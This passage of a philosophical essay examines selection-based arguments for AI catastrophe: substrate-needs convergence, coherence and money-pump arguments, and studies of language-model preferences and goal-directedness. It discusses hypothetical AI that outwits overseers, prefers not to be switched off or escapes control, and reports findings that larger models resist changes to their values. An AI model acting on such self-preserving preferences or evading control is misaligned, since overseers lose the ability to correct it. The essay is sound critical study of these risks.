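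Boudry and Friederich further weaken the case for a purely Darwinian catastrophe by arguing that AI systems intelligent enough to outwit humanity will probably also be intelligent enough to plan their own successors, so selection will no longer be blind. A disaster might still follow, but the aims of the systems doing the planning would then explain it. Hendrycks's idea of *fitness convergence* has this form. He imagines AI systems that can edit their own values, and expects those that consciously value their own spread to displace the rest. Such systems are agents in the strong sense, whatever process produced them.

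One route to catastrophe would require no planning. According to the HUN-REN summary, AI systems and people draw on common resources, so an efficient self-replicator will sooner or later divert some that people need to survive, much as an algal bloom can suffocate the fish in a lake. Boudry doubts that this would lead to catastrophe. Computer viruses and their hunters have been in an arms race for decades without one, parasites rarely exterminate their hosts, and obedient AI systems could help track down the feral ones. But a parasite that kills off its hosts dies with them, and computer viruses still depend on people to build the machines and keep the electricity on. His analogies are therefore reassuring only about replicators that need people, and not about machines that could mine, manufacture and generate power for themselves.

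## The argument that self-sustaining machines drift toward their own needs

Hendrycks's argument is about competition between whole AI systems, while *substrate-needs convergence* applies selection to the parts inside a single system. Of all the goal-free versions, it relies on goals the least. According to this theory, a self-sustaining AI would eventually make the Earth uninhabitable even if it began with exactly the values people wanted, because its parts would drift toward whatever keeps such parts in existence. "Substrate" means the physical material something is made of, mostly silicon and metal for machines and living tissue for people.

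Forrest Landry, a systems theorist and philosopher of design, developed the argument, and Remmelt Ellen has explained it in a series of essays. The theory is narrower than its conclusion suggests because, according to the short introduction *Substrate Needs Convergence*, it covers only AI comprehensive enough to form a self-sufficient machine ecosystem that persists over time. Such an ecosystem would have to run its own mines, refineries, chip factories and power stations, and none exists yet.

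### Five premises

Will Petillo laid out the theory in nine steps in *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, without taking a side on whether it is true. The steps can be condensed into five premises and a conclusion.

1. People build machinery that can sustain itself without them. Its parts wear out, so it must also make their replacements.
2. The machinery's code and parts keep changing, partly in ways that it cannot foresee.
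3. Changes that help the parts carrying them to last or multiply become more common.
4. The physical conditions that machines need conflict with those that living things need.
5. No controller, however intelligent, can track and correct enough of the machinery's effects to stop this drift.
6. So the machinery gradually changes the Earth to suit its own parts, until nothing living can survive there.

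The second premise covers much more than copying errors. A system that learns keeps writing new code, factories never make perfectly identical parts, and an old part can do something new when placed next to a different one. Ellen's favourite illustration is toxoplasma, a parasite that makes infected rats lose their fear of the smell of cats. When a cat eats the rat, the parasite reaches the host in which it reproduces. It does this without a plan, and it needs no navigation system of its own because it redirects the rat's. Ellen thinks changes inside a machine ecosystem could spread in the same way, often without harming the rest of the machinery, so nothing would trigger their suppression.

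The fourth premise is about chemistry. Silicon melts at about 1,400 °C, and making wafers from it involves chemicals that would kill a person, while the human body must always stay close to room temperature. A critic of the theory supplied what may be its best precedent, the release of oxygen by early microbes. Biologists think this oxygen poisoned much of the older life that couldn't tolerate it, though no microbe was aiming to do so.

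Different needs don't have to conflict, however. People already live near chip factories, because the heat and chemicals stay inside. Ellen replies that temperature is misleadingly easy to contain, and that machines would also need innumerable subtler conditions. But people can live alongside a few factories with unusual requirements, so the premise depends mostly on unlimited growth, which would cover the planet with them. Petillo considers the objection that machines might stop growing when the last pockets of nature are no longer worth the effort of taking over. He answers that selection acts on every part all the time, so the sceptic must explain why any place would stay off limits. That shifts the burden of proof without meeting it, and some land does stay unfarmed because farming it doesn't pay.

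Petillo has a better answer to the related question of why human industry hasn't already had this effect. People who wreck their surroundings suffer for it, which pushes them, slowly and unreliably, toward restraint. Machines that didn't need air, soil or other species would not be harmed by this damage.

### Needs that are not motives

Ellen presents substrate-needs convergence as the hidden complement of instrumental convergence. Instrumental convergence needs a system that works out what would help it achieve its goals. Substrate-needs convergence relies on selection from outside the system, which requires no such reasoning. Some parts happen to affect their surroundings in ways that keep parts like them in existence, and those parts remain.

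Ellen objected when a critic wrote that the machines' needs would give them an "incentive" or a "motive" to come and despoil the Earth. He pointed out that small dinosaurs had no incentive to turn the filaments on their forelimbs into feathers, and they weren't working toward flight. He even objected to a paraphrase in which machines would destroy the biosphere "in order to" make new parts, because the phrase implies an intention.

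Petillo words the theory less strictly than Ellen. In *Lenses of Control*, the follow-up to his summary, he calls it an extension of instrumental convergence, in which an AI's goal system places an *implicit value* on expanding its own substrate, and this value eventually overrides the explicit ones. He also describes growth as an "emergent goal". These phrases make the theory easier to understand, but they obscure what is new about it. If the growth comes from the AI's values, the theory is a claim about what an AI will want, and the familiar disputes about goals apply to it. Ellen's wording avoids those disputes because it requires only the weak sense of goal-directedness, and only for the population of parts.

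### Can a controller keep up?

Nearly everyone who has discussed the theory agrees that it depends on whether the fifth premise is true. Ellen argues for that premise by comparing control with selection. A controller has to measure its surroundings, model them, simulate what may happen, compare the result with its target, and send out a correction. Each step captures only part of the world, whereas selection acts on any physical effect that helps a part to persist, whether or not anybody has measured it. He argues that more intelligence doesn't solve this problem because it requires more components, and the number of possible interactions among them grows faster than the ability to track them.

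Petillo illustrates the limits of prediction with physics. The atoms of a gas move chaotically, but their motions average out, so the pressure is predictable. But when three bodies orbit one another, small measurement errors grow until the forecast is useless. If the world is more like the three bodies, no AI could foresee all the consequences of its actions.

Control doesn't always require prediction, though. A thermostat reacts to the temperature without forecasting the weather. The James Webb space telescope orbits a point where small errors in its path would grow, so engineers correct them with engine burns every few weeks. Landry's best reply is that these controllers know which quantity to watch. In the comments on *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, he mentions the Boeing aircraft that lost a door in flight because someone had failed to put in the bolts and nobody had caught it, even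 though two earlier crashes had already led to tighter controls. He says failures happen wherever people forgot to look, and a machine ecosystem that keeps learning would keep creating new places that need checking.

The Boeing case supports the modest claim that control is never perfect, but the theory also requires errors to accumulate, and a missing bolt doesn't copy itself. In the earlier calculation, even a variant that spread faster than its rivals died out if developers deleted enough of its copies each round. Ellen writes that to deny evolution inside the machinery, one would have to assume that none of its quadrillions of variants ever has any advantage. He is right that this would be absurd, but critics can grant that variants have advantages and need only argue that correction removes each dangerous variant faster than it spreads. The existence of selection doesn't establish the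 fifth premise, which is that for some dangerous variant, correction will never be fast enough.

Critics suggest several ways an AI could keep up. Engineers can make copying errors as rare as they like by storing extra information that exposes any change. An AI could also have many copies of itself compare their entire code and switch off any that differ, which would leave no variation for selection to act on. Ellen replies that this works when there is a fixed original to check against, but a system that learns is supposed to change, so a difference from yesterday's code isn't necessarily an error. He adds that someone can hide a harmful response to a rare trigger inside a neural network so that no feasible amount of computation would find it.

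This is a good reply to the simplest version of the objection, but it is weaker if the AI freezes its goals and checking procedures and lets only its knowledge of the world change. Ellen thinks the checker would have to learn too, to anticipate what the rest of the system might do, and would then need its own checker. That depends on how much the checker must understand. For example, a rule that forbids unregistered factories needs less updating than a rule that forbids anything harmful.

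Another commenter proposed a hundred layers of defence, each of which would raise the alarm if another failed. If each layer independently had a 1% chance of failing in a given year, the chance that all of them would fail in the same year would be 1 in 10^200. But if the layers share a blind spot, and there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that some variant finds it, the chance of that happening within 500 years is about 39%. Adding another nine hundred layers with the same blind spot would not change that figure. So the dispute is largely about whether an AI could build safeguards that fail for unrelated reasons, which is an engineering question that a general argument about control cannot settle.

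In his summary, Petillo claims only that the theory is plausible, though he reports that some of its proponents think they can prove it. When a commenter asked for a link to the proof, Ellen asked whether people would recognise a proof in an unfamiliar formal language, and said that explaining the argument's general structure had to come first. Petillo later wrote that the crucial inequality depends on mathematics from control theory that he doesn't understand well enough to present. Landry may have a sound derivation, but the public case for the premise consists mainly of analogies, some of which suggest the opposite.

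### How long, and among what

Even if the drift is real, it might be too slow to matter. Landry estimates that it would destroy the ecosystem in less than 500 years. Ellen gives reasons to expect it to be fast: machines would start with working code instead of having to evolve it, they can copy code almost instantly, and they can replace hardware in months, whereas people take decades to grow up. These advantages would make the process faster than biological evolution, which took more than three billion years to produce a species that could wipe itself out, but Ellen says he can't calculate the rate.

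The one figure he offers is that waste heat will make the Earth's surface hot enough to melt lead within 400 years if technology's use of energy keeps growing as it has for about a thousand years. That calculation doesn't include selection among machine parts, so it would hold equally for people who kept increasing their energy use at that rate, or for machines that did exactly what their designers intended. How long the drift would take is therefore still open, and it affects the practical conclusion. One commenter noted that if the drift took longer than humanity would otherwise survive, the theory could be correct and people might still be better off with the AI.

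It is also unclear what selection would act on if there were only one AI. Ellen answers that selection also happens inside a single body, where cancer cells multiply at the expense of their neighbours and stretches of DNA spread through the genome without benefiting the organism. A large AI would likewise consist of many pieces of code and hardware, and some would be copied more than others.

The comparison with cancer is fair, but Boudry and Friederich's distinction between domesticated and feral populations applies here too. A chip can't copy itself as a cancer cell does, and a factory makes more chips of a given design only if whatever runs the factory orders them. As long as a central AI decides which parts to make, the parts are domesticated and the AI is their breeder. Petillo grants that the comparison doesn't settle whether an AI would be better or worse than an immune system at suppressing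 rogue parts, since its intelligence might help but its size and complexity might hurt.

### Goals as the safeguard

In the standard argument, stable goals make an AI dangerous because it will work around anything that gets in their way. In this debate, stable goals are what might keep people safe. The critics who propose error correction and layers of defence picture an AI that is goal-directed in the strong sense, one that goes on caring about people for centuries and keeps finding new ways to protect that concern from change. The theory's conclusion follows only if such an AI would fail, so an argument meant to do without goals still requires proving something about them. Petillo makes this explicit by wording the fifth premise as a claim that the controller can't preserve the AI's "goal-directed subsystems".

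Ellen argues that learning is more basic than goals. A goal exists only as long as some code and hardware implement it, and disappears if other variants crowd out that code. This is true, but an AI that understood it would have a strong reason to keep its code from being crowded out. If its goals changed, it would stop pursuing its present ones, so nearly any goal gives a system a reason to protect that goal, just as it gives a reason to avoid shutdown. If instrumental convergence holds, it would therefore work against the drift toward the machines' own needs.

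Some objections hold that machines might restrain themselves. One critic asked why there are still cows in India, where the Hindu majority has never accepted eating them. If a human culture can keep such a rule for thousands of years, perhaps a machine civilization could keep a rule to leave the Earth alone. Ellen replies that a few thousand years is a short time in evolution, that cows need almost the same environment as people, and that nearly all machines would have to show restraint, because if most of them left for other planets, those that stayed behind would multiply. The last point is the strongest, but it assumes that the machines that left couldn't police the ones that stayed.

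An AI might also conclude that the theory is true and act on it. A commenter compared it to a villager who learns that a werewolf's bite will turn him into a monster at the next full moon, and who might kill himself first because he loves his village. Landry objected that the story assumes a caring AI, which the theory says is impossible. But Petillo asks in the summary whether it would be enough for an AI to start out aligned with human values, so the commenter could fairly assume a caring AI for as long as those values last. Petillo's own replies are more persuasive. By the time an AI noticed the problem, its parts might already be spread around the world, and shutting down would favour whichever parts were hardest to switch off. If it held back earlier, say by leaving some essential task to people, another developer might build one that didn't.

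People who doubt the standard argument may not be able to use all of these objections consistently. Boudry, for instance, thinks AI systems won't have lasting goals of their own. If he is right, no AI will protect its good values for centuries either, and a critic who shares his view would have to rely on people to stop the drift.

### Does "fully autonomous" already assume an agent?

People could stop the drift in its early stages by switching the machinery off, even without understanding all of its effects. The theory therefore has to explain why nobody does, but it has already assumed that they can't. Petillo's summary starts from the view, common in alignment research, that people won't be able to control a superintelligent AI with guardrails or off switches. The usual reason for that view is that the AI would resist, which is an argument about agents. Another possible reason is that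 people would depend on the AI too much to switch it off. This doesn't require resistance, but it explains the loss of control by how people came to hand everything over, not by the drift of machine parts.

Ellen defines *fully autonomous* AI without reference to wants, as machinery that learns code which keeps it going without people or other living things. A rainforest also sustains itself without people and isn't an agent, but it doesn't depend on chip factories as this machinery would. If a mine floods or a supplier's furnace fails, the machinery has to diagnose the fault, consider alternatives and reorganize production without human help, perhaps months before a shortage. Elsewhere Ellen defines general AI partly by its ability to optimize its components for outcomes that it tracks across many domains. A system that does this represents outcomes and chooses among ways to reach them.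 Doing so as conditions change requires something very close to agency in the strong sense, at least for the goal of staying in operation.

It doesn't follow that the machinery would seek power over anyone. Planners could run every mine and factory competently on behalf of human owners while selection among the parts slowly poisoned the air. That harm requires only the weak sense of goal-directedness, so Ellen succeeds in removing the motive for destruction. But the first premise still depends on the strong sense, through the word "autonomous", if the reason nobody can switch the machinery off is that it would stop them.

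## Whether pressure for coherence makes selected systems goal-directed

Selection can spread a harmful trait through a population that plans nothing, but the worst outcomes in the last two arguments still involve planners. Hendrycks's AI systems outwit their overseers, and Ellen's machinery reorganizes itself when a mine floods. Some people think selection would also produce planners. In their view, systems with inconsistent preferences waste money and opportunities, so competition and training will eliminate them and leave systems that pursue consistent ends effectively. If this view is right, an argument could start from copying and differences in fitness, without mentioning goals, and conclude that agents will emerge.

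### Paying to go in a circle

*Coherence* means having preferences that satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory. A coherent chooser acts as if it assigned each outcome a number, called a *utility*, and always picked the option with the highest probability-weighted average utility. For example, it would choose a fair coin toss that gives a utility of 10 for heads and 0 for tails over a certain utility of 4, because the toss averages 5.

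The usual reason for expecting coherence is the *money pump*. Suppose a system prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay 1 unit of money for any swap it likes. Starting with A, it pays 1 unit to swap A for C, another to swap C for B, and a third to swap B for A. It then has A again but is 3 units poorer, and a trading partner could repeat the cycle until the system ran out of money.

*What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (AI Impacts, 2021) uses an apple, a pear and a quince as the three things, and the system could have spent the money on more fruit. That alternative matters because a system with no use for money would lose nothing it cared about.

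Much of the dispute about money pumps and AI took place in Grace (2021), *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, and the discussion around it. The essay replies to the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, who described on the forum LessWrong a four-step argument he used to hear. People will build superintelligent agents. These agents will follow the principles of rationality, and so satisfy the axioms. We can therefore model them as maximizing expected utility. So they will seek power as a means to their ends, and kill everyone. The last step is surprising because the first three don't assume that the agents want anything in particular.

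### Any behaviour maximizes something

Shah accepts that a system that cares about fairly simple things, and pursues them skilfully, will look like an expected utility maximizer, but he denies that the mathematics can show that a system cares about anything. A robot that only twitches perfectly maximizes a utility function that assigns 1 to whatever the robot does in each situation, where a situation includes the whole past, and 0 to everything else. A stone maximizes a function constructed in the same way. So if utility can be assigned to any history, we learn nothing about what a system will do from the fact that it maximizes expected utility.

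The trader in the money pump can be made coherent in the same way. If the history in which it goes from A to C to B and back to A while paying 3 units has a utility of 1, and every other history has a utility of 0, then the trader got exactly what it wanted. Grace gives the example of a traveller who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. The traveller ends up in the same place with less money, as in a money pump, but wanted the days in between.

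The money pump argument persuades people because they assume that the trader cares about what it ends up holding and not about the trades that got it there. This is usually a sensible assumption for a program that buys supplies, but it means the argument starts by giving the program a goal, though a very modest one.

### From weak goals to strong ones

Grace makes two objections to Shah. One is that he treats the question as one of logical implication, when we want to know which behaviour is likely. Coherence could rule out no behaviour and still make some kinds much more common. The other is that a system's coherence depends on the preferences and beliefs it actually has, so an observer's ability to explain its behaviour as coherent doesn't make it coherent.

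She illustrates the second point with two parked cars, each with a couple inside. One couple are enjoying each other's company. The other couple are still there because they can't agree whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea. The cars look the same from the outside, but we should expect the second one to drive off eventually, once the couple agree. Inconsistent preferences inside a machine might likewise create a reason for change that nobody could see in its behaviour so far.

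Her more realistic case is an assistant that buys a gym membership for its user. It agrees to $5 a week, then upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. It now pays $6 a week for a membership with morning classes the user can't attend, which wastes $52 a year compared with the original membership. One can invent a utility function that this sequence maximizes. But if the assistant only wants its user to have a good membership and more money, it has a reason to change how it makes such decisions.

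Grace then argues that becoming more coherent will usually make a system more goal-directed in the ordinary sense. A system that values a red ball at anything between ten and fifteen blue ones will probably settle on a figure such as twelve, rather than acquire an unrelated goal. It will also waste less. She compares an incoherent system to a company that rotates through three chief executives, each of whom undoes some of the last one's work, so that the company has less effect on the world than it would under any one of them. Coherence therefore makes a system more effective at what it was already inclined to do, and will rarely turn one that cares about money or clicks into a robot that twitches aimlessly.

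Shah's reply showed that he and Grace disagreed less than they had thought. Grace separated two claims. A system "weakly has goals" if it has some drive toward something, at least sometimes. This is a weaker condition than the thermostat's kind of goal-directedness, which requires reliability. A system "strongly has goals" if it pursues outcomes consistently and effectively. Grace argued for the step from the first condition to the second. Shah agreed that this step makes sense, though he didn't know how strong the effect was. He said he had been disputing the earlier step, from "intelligent" to "weakly has goals". He thought it plausible that a superintelligent *expert system*, a program that answers questions from a store of knowledge and rules, would not care about anything. He also thought it at best questionable whether GPT-3, the leading language model of the time, cared about anything.

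Grace agreed that the pressure for coherence probably doesn't exist where goal-directedness is zero. She wasn't sure whether it becomes substantial as soon as a system has any goals, or stays weak until the system is nearly a perfect maximizer. Humans are a reason to expect it to be weak, because people still make inconsistent choices after our species has had hundreds of thousands of years to improve. One example is the *Allais paradox*, a pair of choices between gambles that many people answer in a way no utility function allows. Another commenter noted that obsession and addiction are very single-minded, but they haven't come to dominate among intelligent animals, which mostly compromise among several goals.

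### What a utility function leaves out

Ngo thought that Grace's reply missed the main problem. If utilities come from behaviour, every system has them, as Shah showed. Grace says they come from something inside the system, but her footnote on what counts as a preference describes a tendency to produce actions that favour certain outcomes across a range of circumstances, which is still behaviour. Ngo therefore thought the claim that systems with weak goals will become expected utility maximizers was unclear rather than false, because nobody yet knew what it meant for a real machine.

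Ngo compared utility to the health points of video game characters, who die when their points reach zero. One could prove theorems about health points, such as that having more is always better, and real people do die if they suffer enough damage, but it doesn't follow that people have health points. Daniel Kokotajlo, another participant, replied that a theorem would be very valuable if it showed that doctors who triage well must act as if each patient had a number of such points. Ngo agreed that this might help with triage, but he wouldn't want anyone to design an artificial liver by maximizing its health points, because the concept doesn't describe cells or metabolism.

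Ngo's objection weakens only part of the argument from selection. Selection acts on what systems do, so it can favour less wasteful systems whether or not anybody has a theory of their internal workings. But the catastrophic conclusions need goal-directedness in the strong sense, which is a claim about those internal workings. A theorem about trades can't establish that claim without the theory that Ngo finds missing.

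### Selecting traders that want nothing

Suppose a thousand purchasing programs follow fixed rules, and ten of them have rules that sometimes make them trade in circles. Each program earns 5 units a month and costs 4 to run, and trading in circles costs the ten faulty ones another 3 a month on average. The other programs gain 1 unit a month, while the faulty ones lose 2 until they run out of money and their owners stop renewing them. The faulty programs disappear even though none of the thousand has any preferences. Grace allows for this in her essay, writing that competition probably creates a similar pressure toward coherence in how systems value the resources they need to survive.

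The surviving programs, however, are not planners but programs whose rules happened not to waste money in the trades that came up. If a new kind of trade exposes another circle, they will lose money as readily as the ten did. An owner could also save the faulty programs without giving them consistent values, by adding a rule against buying back anything sold in the past month. A commenter under KatjaGrace's post expected such fixes in general, because becoming coherent sounds difficult and a simple fix for one money pump will often be preferable. The fix also reduces the pressure to change anything else.

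Blind selection therefore gives some support to the claim that selected systems are goal-directed in the weak sense, since a population of traders keeps its money despite attempts to take it. It would support the strong sense only if new traps were so frequent and varied that patching rules one by one took more resources than building a system that works out the consequences of its trades. This may well be true of a financial market, but it is less obviously true of a customer service program.

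### Are there any coherence theorems?

Even for systems that do have preferences, the money pump proves less than people have often claimed. In *There are no coherence theorems*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley disputes the claim that any agent who can't be represented as maximizing expected utility is liable to choose something worse, by its own standards, than another option it had. He examined the theorems people cite for this and found that none establishes it. The best known, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, shows that preferences fit a utility function if and only if they satisfy four axioms, but it isn't about exploitation. Other results do concern guaranteed losses, but they either constrain only an agent's degrees of belief or assume two of the axioms from the start.

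Thornley disputes the axiom of *completeness*, which requires that, for any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. He points out that an agent may do neither. Someone might have to choose between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album and prefer neither. If they were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them prefer it, just as adding a dollar to one of two equal piles of cash would make them prefer that pile. But they may still prefer neither after the dollar is added, in which case they have a *preferential gap*.

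Thornley proposes that an agent with a preference gap can avoid money pumps by never choosing an option worse than one it has already turned down. Suppose the agent can take the egg or move on to a second choice, between the album and the same egg minus a dollar. It has no preference between the egg and the album, so it may move on. It also has no preference between the album and the slightly worse egg, so without the policy it may take that egg and lose a dollar for nothing. Under the policy, it can still move on but must then take the album. Thornley proves, on some assumptions, that the policy protects the agent from all pumps of this type and never requires it to act against a preference.

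Johan Gustafsson, a philosopher who has written a book defending money-pump arguments, objected in the comments that the policy gives the agent no good reason at the second choice. The whole egg is no longer on offer, and he saw no reason why it should matter that it once was. This may be a fair point about rationality, but Thornley is asking what advanced AI systems will do, and a system with a good memory could follow the policy whether or not it is rational. Another commenter suggested that the agent fills in the gaps in its preferences over time, because after choosing the album over the egg it behaves as if it preferred the album to any worse egg. Thornley agreed, but only once the agent has turned down a wide enough range of options, which might take a very long time or never happen.

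None of this helps the trader that goes in circles. Shah pointed out that a small theorem about that case is easy to prove. Suppose a system has a price for moving between any two situations, and no round trip costs it money overall. If it would pay 2 units to go from the first situation to the second, and 3 to go from the second to the third, it must demand at least 5 to go back to the first. Thornley accepted the theorem but replied that it rules out only cycles. A system without cycles may still have gaps in its preferences, so it needn't be an expected utility maximizer.

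Thornley has undermined the claim that every capable system will behave as if it had a single utility function, but a system with preferential gaps could still be dangerous. The AI that runs a company might have no preference between two very different business strategies, yet prefer any strategy in which it stays on to any in which somebody switches it off. The strong sense requires lasting ends and plans, and a system can have these without complete preferences.

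### Whether anyone would exploit the system

Adam Bales, another philosopher, asks whether advanced AI would avoid exploitation in *Will AI avoid exploitation?* (listed on PhilPeople as *Philosophical Studies*, 2025). He thinks immunity to money pumps has smaller benefits and greater drawbacks than the argument assumes.

An inconsistency in an AI's preferences does no harm until somebody finds it, wants to exploit it and has the right things to trade. Someone who wanted to take advantage of an AI usually wouldn't bother with a money pump, since fraudsters can profit from false information and good investors from better information than other people have. An AI with perfectly consistent preferences would still be vulnerable to both. Making preferences consistent also takes effort that developers could spend on making the system better at detecting fraud, and no computer can calculate expected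 utilities exactly over a detailed picture of the world.

Company boards are a good example of his point. Suppose Alice ranks three projects X, Y, Z, Bob ranks them Y, Z, X, and Carol ranks them Z, X, Y. A majority then prefers X to Y (Alice and Carol), Y to Z (Alice and Bob), and Z to X (Bob and Carol). The board therefore has circular preferences, like the trader in the money pump. Yet boards in very competitive industries still decide by majority vote, presumably because such circles are rare or because voting has other advantages.

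Bales still expects pressure for coherence to push AI systems somewhat closer to expected utility maximization, especially in situations where people are likely to exploit them. He adds that this helps us predict their behaviour only if we already know something about what they assign utility to. Shah's point about histories applies here too.

### Why people may build agents anyway

Shah has never denied that future AI may well be goal-directed. In a comment on Thornley's essay, he wrote that there are plausible arguments for expecting it that don't rely on coherence. The main one is that people have goals and want machines that help achieve them. A manager who has to approve every step loses most of the benefit of an assistant that works faster and knows more. It is easier to state the result and let the assistant find the way. Machines that search for ways to reach a result can also find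 ones that no human would have thought of, as AlphaGo did with a famous move in its 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol.

Training may also push systems toward coherence. In *reinforcement learning*, a system tries different actions, and training strengthens those that score well. Suppose developers score a delivery robot by how long it takes to reach an address, and one version drives round the same block twice before setting off. That version scores lower, so training makes the detour rarer. We don't have to assume that the robot cares about arriving, because the developers care and have built that into the score. The score therefore gives a reason to count outcomes and not routes, which the case of the twitching robot lacked.

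Such a score creates pressure only within the tasks to which developers apply it. A robot that is very good at reaching addresses needn't have goals about what happens after the delivery. A machine can also plan over a short period for a person with long-term aims. For example, the person might decide each morning what an assistant should do, and the assistant might plan only until the evening. Shah doesn't consider this arrangement safe, since a lot can go wrong in a day if the planner is powerful enough. But it would give the assistant much less reason to protect itself over the years, which weakens the case for expecting instrumental convergence. However, the most valuable tasks, such as running a company, take years, and customers will want systems that can handle them with few instructions.

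This is a good argument for expecting agents, and probably a better one than the money pump. It is also essentially Carlsmith's second premise, that people will have strong incentives to build planning systems. In a selection argument that uses it, the conclusion that agents will emerge depends on the added premise that the people doing the selecting prefer them, and doesn't follow from variation and copying alone.

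### Consistent preferences in language models

Experiments on current systems can show whether consistency and goal-directedness appear together. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin, Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) tested 18 open-source and 5 proprietary language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. They repeatedly showed each model two of these and asked which it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They also swapped the order to cancel out any bias toward the first option.

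Answers from language models vary, so they fitted a statistical model in which every outcome has an average utility μ and a variance σ². The probability that the language model chooses *x* over *y* is then

Φ((μ*x* − μ*y*) / √(σ²*x* + σ²*y*)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If *x* has an average of 1 and *y* of 0, and both have a variance of 0.5, the formula gives Φ(1), or about 84%. The better this predicts the choices, the more the language model resembles something with a utility function.

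The predictions became more accurate as the models became larger. In the largest ones, fewer than 1% of randomly chosen triples of outcomes formed a circle like the one in the money pump. Tossing coins to choose the answers would produce a circle in a quarter of triples, since two of the eight possible patterns are circular. The utilities of gambles also came closer to the average utility of their possible results. In 20 small scenarios, one state made a good final outcome more likely than another did, for example 70% rather than 20%. Larger models came closer to valuing these earlier states as means to the final ones. This pattern disappeared when the researchers substituted unrealistic probabilities, so it seems to reflect information the models learned about causes and effects.

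Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in these models "in a meaningful sense". Nobody had been trading with these models and eliminating the inconsistent ones, which is the kind of pressure the selection argument relies on. Larger models also had more similar utilities, and the researchers suspect this is because the models learned from overlapping text. So the models may have learned consistent rankings from text, much as they learned grammar, without any pressure from exploitation.

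Their tests don't settle the dispute about completeness either. The researchers take decisive answers as a sign of completeness, but a model that must answer "A" or "B" cannot reply that it has no preference. Testing for a preferential gap would require finding closely matched options, improving one slightly, as with the egg and the dollar, and checking whether the model's choice changes.

One result even counts against coherence. When models chose between $1,000 now and a larger sum up to 60 months later, GPT-4o's choices followed a *hyperbolic* curve, in which the value of money falls steeply over the first months of delay and then more slowly. This curve fitted larger models better, while the *exponential* curve that consistent choice over time requires fitted them worse. Suppose a system divides a sum by 1 + 0.2 × the number of months it has to wait. It prefers $1,000 now to $1,150 next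 month, which it values at only $958. But it prefers $1,150 in 13 months to $1,000 in 12, by $319 to $294. If it uses the same formula a year later, it will prefer the $1,000. It would therefore pay a small fee now to exchange the earlier payment for the later one, and another fee in a year to reverse the exchange. The researchers interpret the curve as a sign that larger models give considerable weight to the distant future. They may be right, but the curve would also leave those models open to this kind of money pump.

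What the models preferred is separate from how consistently they preferred it. Larger models were more averse to outcomes in which an AI gains power by coercion, although some capable models were exceptions. Models moderately liked other kinds of power, regardless of their size. Larger models were also less willing to have their values changed later, as the standard argument predicts, but the researchers add that this doesn't mean present models actively resist such changes.

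### From stated preferences to action

A model that answers a questionnaire consistently may not act on its answers. Mazeika and colleagues tested this with open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum. In more than 60% of cases, the largest models named the option to which they had earlier given the highest utility. This is evidence of a link between the models' earlier answers and their choices, but they named something else in a large minority of cases, and naming a painting takes no sustained effort.

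*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) reports a more demanding test. It defines goal-directedness as the extent to which a model uses its abilities to pursue the goal it has been given. Success alone is a bad measure of this, because a capable model may succeed without using its abilities fully, and a weak one may fail even when it does. For example, suppose a model can reliably read a supplier's price when asked. If it is told to find the cheapest of twenty suppliers but picks the cheapest after checking only six, it hasn't fully used that ability. On four main tasks, most of the models tested from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI were not fully goal-directed in this sense.

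A more recent experiment, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), comes closer to the strong sense because it examines both what an agent does and what it represents. The researchers first tested the agent's abilities, then altered its surroundings and gave it tasks with several goals. They also used *probes*, simple programs trained to read information from a network's internal activity, to look for information about the goal before and after the agent reasoned. The agent coped well with changes that left the task equally hard, and with tasks in which it had to achieve one thing to achieve another. But its behaviour depended on the task's difficulty, and things that looked like goals but were irrelevant to the task could influence it.

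A system that is goal-directed in the strong sense keeps the same ends when irrelevant features change, so it should not be so easy to distract. But handling intermediate goals is a large part of planning. This agent therefore seems to have some of the abilities on Ngo's list to a considerable degree and others much less. In both tests, the person who set the task also chose the goal, so a high score would show that a model pursues an assigned goal well, but would not show that it has lasting ends of its own.

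Developers have released much more capable models since the two 2025 studies, so the studies' exact figures are a poor guide to current systems. The contrast between their findings is still informative. One group found preferences that fit a utility function more and more closely, while the other found that most models didn't fully use their abilities even for a goal they had just been given. The two groups may have tested different models, but their results fit Shah's view that consistent preferences and goal-directed behaviour are different things.

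### When the pressure acts

AI Impacts lists roughly four conditions under which an incoherent system would reform itself. It must be able to detect the inconsistency. The likely losses must be large enough to be worth its attention. It must regard them as losses, rather than conclude that giving money away is good because each step was good. And it must be able to change its own preferences. Current language models meet these conditions poorly, as they don't normally rewrite themselves between tasks.

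Selection can replace the first and the last of the four, because developers and markets can remove a wasteful system that has never noticed its mistakes. But the losses still have to occur. As with the shutdown-resistant copies, a small difference in growth decides the outcome. A more coherent variant that spreads 2% faster per round than its rivals will eventually take over, but if the extra computation needed to stay coherent slows its spread by 3%, it will gradually disappear. Which happens depends on how often inconsistency causes losses in that environment and how easily a special rule could prevent the same losses.

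The selected system must also have some preferences about outcomes, or the people and markets that select it must judge it by its results. Variation, retention and differential fitness don't guarantee this. A program may spread because it is cheap, comes installed on every phone, or is enjoyable to talk to, and none of these advantages grows when its preferences become more consistent.

If systems are selected for results within a single task, pressure for coherence favours competence at that task. It would favour the lasting goals that takeover scenarios require only if developers or markets selected systems for results that take years, in circumstances too varied for any set of fixed rules to handle. An argument from selection that relies on coherence therefore needs the further premise that such selection happens, and the best evidence for that premise is what customers will pay for.

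## The argument from optimization: wrong targets and dangerous plans

Coherence arguments are meant to show that AI systems will acquire goals, whereas arguments from optimization begin with a way of scoring the world and a process that pushes it toward a high score. They come in two versions. The *proxy argument* is that the score leaves out something people care about, and enough optimization will destroy whatever it leaves out. The *plan argument* is that most plans for achieving very difficult things are dangerous, whoever wrote them, because they include gaining resources and avoiding interference.

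### A score that leaves something out

A *proxy* is a measurable target that stands in for what people care about. For example, the owners of a video site may want people to spend their time there well, but clicks are easier to count, so the site ranks videos by expected clicks. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out when using a proxy does lasting damage.

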